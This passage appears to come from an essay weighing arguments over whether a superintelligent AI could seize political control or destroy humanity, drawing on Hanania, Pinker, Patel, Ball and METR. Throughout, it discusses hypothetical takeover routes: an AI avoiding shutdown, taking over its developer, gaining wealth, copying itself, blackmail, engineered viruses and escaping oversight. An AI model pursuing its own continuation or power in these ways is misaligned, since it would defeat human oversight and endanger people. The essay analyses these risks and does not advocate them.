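The summer result is a statistical tie, but the bots' progress was uneven. In mid-2025 they were 20 points behind, and Metaculus saw "no clear trend emerging". Less than a year later they had almost caught up, and the small change since spring could easily be chance.

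The scores so far fit two possibilities. The professionals may already be about as accurate as anyone can be, in which case the bots would catch up and then stop improving, or the bots may be passing the human level on their way to something better. Two close seasons aren't enough to tell which is true, and a score measured against humans can't show how much more accurate a forecaster could be. Four of the ten professionals, taken individually, still beat every bot.

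The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, although the institute had last collected their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company hasn't found AI to be superforecasters' equal in a small sample of its own client projects, but it sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in saying so. It also fairly points out that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. A plan to take over a country would depend on much longer chains of events.

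It would also depend on knowing how to change events, which is a different skill. A bot might correctly give a bill a 30% chance of passing without being able to work out how to raise that to 60%. So these results show that AI can match skilled humans at predicting politics and other news, which the argument from complexity gave no reason to expect, but they don't show that AI can change what happens.

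### Taking power one step at a time

Hanania anticipates the objection that the machine might not need a master plan. It could first use its intelligence to avoid being switched off, then gain control of the company that built it, and then grab more power whenever it had the chance. He answers that each step brings harder opponents. Outwitting a few engineers doesn't mean it could take over a state, and taking over a state doesn't mean it could take over the world. Delay also gives people time to adjust and to build other AIs, including some designed to stop it.

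This is a much better argument than the one about simulation, because it doesn't depend on what anyone can model. But the machine's resources would grow along with its opposition, and Hanania gives no reason to think the opposition would grow faster. People also can't adjust to what they don't notice. Time could work against humans too. One commenter expected businesses to make AI indispensable long before it became dangerous, so it would already be connected to every important lever of power.

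Another commenter, Julius, suggested that the AI get rich first. Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, became a billionaire without appearing in person. A rich AI could pay people for whatever physical work it needed and talk to millions of them individually at the same time. Hanania found this a convincing intermediate step.

The idea that a smarter mind could plan its way to political control sounds less fanciful now. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a startup founder says his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and Alexander believes him. Making $2 million this way is still far from buying a government.

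Other commenters stressed speed. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience more than eleven days in every second. Hanania replied with a passage from Pinker's debate with Aaronson, in which Pinker argued that a constant speedup barely helps when the number of possibilities grows exponentially. If each extra element of a theory doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speedup allows for only about ten more elements. Science also needs experiments, which happen in real time, so nobody can do it all by "deduction from a silicon armchair".

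Hanania called this a better version of his own argument, but admitted that it would only delay a dangerous machine. It applies well to politics, where campaigns take months and trust can take years to build. A fast mind would still have an advantage in any single conversation, since it could research every reply while the other person was talking.

### Authority and trust

The strongest recent argument similar to Hanania's is in an essay that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in May 2026, the source of the forum post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Patel had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Someone pointed out that by this definition Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, it doesn't bring much power,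 since, as Patel writes, "The physicists are not running the world."

According to Patel, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. No amount of individual intelligence would replace that legitimacy. Patel also notes that developers are making AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks like coding, which have little to do with gaining power. He doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives.

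Patel then borrows a contrast from the economist Garett Jones. A person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. The explanation is that intelligent people benefit those around them, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. The national data are disputed. Many estimates come from small or unrepresentative samples, and wealth improves schooling and health, which raise test scores.

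Even if the contrast holds, it isn't reassuring about AI, because it suggests that intelligence brings power when many intelligent minds work together, and an AI can be many minds. One reader of Patel's essay argued that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share memories, and AIs can communicate with each other more easily than with people. Someone replying on the forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. Patel rejects the idea of a lone AI scheming its way to power, but he doesn't conclude that humans will stay in charge, because he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism.

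The same reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. They probably couldn't, which suggests that intelligence matters a lot for gaining power, even though the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Charisma, ambition and willingness to take risks also matter, but an AI might have those too.

Copying an AI doesn't give it legitimacy. Ten thousand copies might cooperate perfectly and still have no authority over a single soldier or tax collector. They would have to persuade people to grant them authority, or act through someone who already had it. This is a serious obstacle to ruling people, and a better reason to believe premise 2 than any argument about complexity. But it makes political control slow and uncertain rather than impossible, and it protects us only while an AI needs people to obey it.

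## Whether an AI would need political control

An AI that kills everyone doesn't need anyone to obey it. Many readers of Hanania's essay made this objection to premise 3, the unstated assumption that an AI must control people before it can overpower them. Hanania put their comments first in his published reply and called them the most important. He wrote that he had been wrong to imagine the AI rising through normal politics "like it's Kevin Spacey in House of Cards", a television drama about a ruthless congressman.

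### Killing without ruling

One commenter, Grant Beaty, wrote that the paperclip maximizer only has to get humans out of the way. Most of these commenters were thinking of engineered disease, which spreads without anyone's consent. The reader who compared the machine's task to driving across America also wrote that a president who orders a nuclear strike doesn't need a model of any individual victim to know that millions of people will die.

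The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, gives an example that shows why ruling is much harder than wrecking things. Engineers already know how to supply a poor city with clean water, but the project fails because residents don't want to pay more, unionized workers fear for their jobs, and armed gangs make money reselling water. A superintelligence might understand all this and still be unable to overcome it. Someone who wanted to wreck the water system wouldn't need any of these people to agree.

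Hanania added other possibilities, such as gaining control of nuclear weapons, hacking critical infrastructure, or collecting embarrassing secrets about powerful people, and noted that only one has to work. Blackmail doesn't really belong on this list, because it works only if the victims do as they are told, so the machine would again have to predict and manage people. Threatening to kill humanity has the same problem, which the machine could avoid only by carrying out the threat.

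If destroying humanity is fairly easy, diminishing returns to intelligence don't protect us. A superintelligence might be no better at it than a moderately intelligent machine, as with multiplication, but only because the moderately intelligent machine could already kill us. We would also get less warning, because the danger would arrive before AI was far ahead of us.

Killing everyone can't be very easy, or someone might have done it. In the 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to commit mass murder with chemical and biological weapons. Its worst attack killed more than a dozen people. That suggests that a small group of humans can't kill everyone, but it doesn't show how far short they fall. If they fall only a little short, more intelligence would still help a great deal.

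An AI with plans for the future would also have to survive after defeating humans. Someone would have to run the power stations and replace broken chips, and one commenter thought this dependence would lead a superintelligence to live peacefully alongside people. Beaty's scenario avoids the problem by starting with humanoid robots, which the paperclip company sells at a huge profit. The AI could get its workforce through ordinary business, without winning an election. But it would have to wait until robots could run a whole economy, a much harder task than killing people. We couldn't count on it to wait, because an AI that misjudged how much it depended on people might kill everyone and break down soon afterwards.

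Hanania accepted the main objection, writing that the comments "were able to shoot down one kind of objection" he had to the case for doom. He now thought that engineering viruses looked like the most promising way to destroy humanity, and that the alignment problem was another reason to shut down such research. AI might learn to engineer viruses alone, but people could at least avoid making that easier.

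This advice makes sense even if no AI turns against us. One reader of Hanania's reply noted that the world already has dictators, terrorists and mass shooters, who could ask an AI to design a deadly virus. If killing is easy enough for a moderately intelligent AI to do, solving the alignment problem won't be enough, because an AI that does what its user intends is still dangerous if that user wants to kill people.

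### Thinking faster

Other commenters agreed that returns to intelligence diminish, but pointed out that a machine has other advantages, such as speed. One commenter, already smart enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, said that an AI able to think and act a million times faster would still win if the two had to play a million games in a week, because no human could keep up.

Hanania admitted that he didn't know how to think about this, and turned to Pinker's debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had imagined an AI that thinks exactly as Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that science needs experiments, and wrote that "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold."

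The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project spends a fraction *e* of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the project becomes 1/(*e* + (1 − *e*)/*s*) times faster. If experiments take half the time, a thousandfold speedup in thinking only about doubles the pace. If they take 1% of the time, the project goes about 91 times faster. The benefit of faster thinking therefore varies widely between fields.

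Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories is exponential. Aaronson called this argument a "switcheroo", because the imagined AI already had Einstein's talent for finding the right theories and was also faster. Mateus Araújo, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, added that scientists don't always use the evidence they have. He said the theory behind special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough Einstein could have discovered special relativity 43 years early without any new experiments.

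Hanania thinks Pinker's answer implies only a delay. An AI might need research institutions to find the best way to kill us, and people could use that time to work on alignment. Elsewhere in the same reply, he doubts that a delay would matter much. He asks what difference it makes whether we all die in 10 years or 100, and suspects that people told the danger was a century away would never get around to preparing for it.

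### AI research as a test

How much time this provides depends partly on how quickly AI can improve AI. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. AI assistance alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one.

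That estimate is uncertain. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give an overall speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Google DeepMind also credits AI with some of its progress. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

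Kavukcuoglu's remark is not a measurement, and AI could be a major factor without speeding up progress much. Research often gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

So far this fits Pinker's view fairly well. AI writes code far faster than people do, but even the higher estimates for Anthropic put the gain in overall progress at about threefold. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI research is also unusually easy to speed up, because its experiments run on computers. A biology lab that has to wait for cells to grow would probably gain less. Pinker's argument is therefore more reassuring about an AI that needs new biology to harm us than about one that only needs better software.

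### Copies and money

An AI could also work as many copies at once. One of Hanania's commenters worried about an AI that persuaded ten thousand people to do something at the same moment, since no human can do that and we have no defenses against it. Another, Julius, imagined a thousand of the world's best hackers working together to get into one person's email.

Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* goes much further, according to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. If a thousand copies of a human-level AI multiplied tenfold each year, there would be 100 million after five years. The report argues that so many copies, sharing knowledge and thinking a hundred times faster than people, would together amount to a superintelligence. This would largely get around premise 1, because no single copy would have to be smarter than a person.

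More copies don't always produce better ideas, though. In a comment on Aaronson's debate, Ernest Davis, another computer scientist, said that a mediocre scientist from 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers. A thousand copies of that scientist would do no better if they all shared the same blind spots. Copying helps most with work that can be split into many separate tasks, such as holding conversations or searching software for flaws, and an AI seeking power would have plenty of work like that.

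Copies could also earn money, and Hanania had accepted Julius's suggestion that wealth might be an intermediate step. But he disagreed with a commenter who proposed that an AI would stop there, with the influence of a "wealthy American businessman". It would still be vulnerable if people struck back, so it would have reason to strike first. If it did stop, Hanania wouldn't be very worried, since the world already has capricious billionaires and giant hedge funds. He joked that the real Elon Musk wastes time trolling on Twitter, whereas a computer version would presumably be more single-minded.

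Money would also weaken the limit Pinker described. A rich AI could pay a thousand laboratories to run experiments at the same time, although it couldn't make any one experiment finish sooner.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

None of this explains how the AI would finally win. Julius admitted that he didn't know how a billionaire AI would go on to take over the world, and didn't think it mattered much. Another commenter defended this kind of gap by arguing that we can't predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the best chess players in history, but can still predict that he will beat his opponent. Hanania replied that people could at least try to identify the easiest paths to disaster, and that closing them might gain a little time.

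The commenter was right that we could lose to a method nobody had foreseen. But the comparison assumes that the game is winnable. Carlsen can't beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, because correct play forces at least a draw. We expect him to win at chess because good players regularly beat weaker ones, and he has done it many times. No AI has taken over the world, so we need some other reason to think one could.

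### Whether destruction is implausibly hard

Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump White House on AI, argues in his 2026 essay *2023* that even a misaligned AI with no special safeguards to stop it would fail to take over the world. He does expect people to build machines smarter than themselves, probably within a decade. But he says such an AI would need capital and secret knowledge, would have to deal with systems that even a superintelligence can't predict, and would have to get past many layers of human oversight. He doesn't think any one of these obstacles would be enough to stop it, but he is confident that together they would.

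To show the limits of prediction, Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain. He thinks no intelligence could work out exactly where its rivers and lakes would be in 50 years faster than by waiting to see. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*, meaning that for some processes no shortcut reaches the result sooner than the process itself.

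Even if an AI can't predict where a river will flow, it could dig a canal to direct the water. One reader of Ball's essay objected that taking over the world doesn't require such exact predictions. The reader thought the important question was whether AI will be able to do every job in the economy, including building the extremely complicated machines that make advanced chips. Humans already do this, so it can't be impossible.

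A longer reply on the forum LessWrong, *what if superintelligence is just weak* (2026), argues that an AI doesn't have to be all-powerful to wipe us out, only better than we are. The post compares us to people who get a tiger cub and should ask what the tiger could do to them in a year. It argues that we should likewise picture a world where AI runs the military, the biology labs and a billion robots.

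In the comments, one reader said the dispute comes down to whether the things that could destroy humanity are "implausibly difficult". This reader thought biological attacks might be, though it was very unclear, but that escaping a developer's control, persuading people and scheming clearly were not. Someone could accept both judgments and still think extinction unlikely, because those last three abilities don't kill anyone by themselves. Another commenter doubted that even giving AI control of the military and the biology labs would guarantee the death of most people, let alone everyone.

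A different commenter objected that Ball's argument would also prove that humans can't cause human extinction. That isn't quite right, because Ball is describing one AI that has to overcome everyone else, and humanity as a whole has no such opponent. But the objection does expose a gap. Ball's obstacles would hinder a long campaign for power, and a catastrophe doesn't require one, since two governments could start a nuclear war that neither wanted.

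The obstacles Ball describes may also shrink over time. He himself imagines a future AI so embedded in critical infrastructure and large organizations that people would struggle to picture life without it. By then, people would have given it access to much of the money and inside knowledge whose absence he expects to hold it back, because they found it useful to do so.
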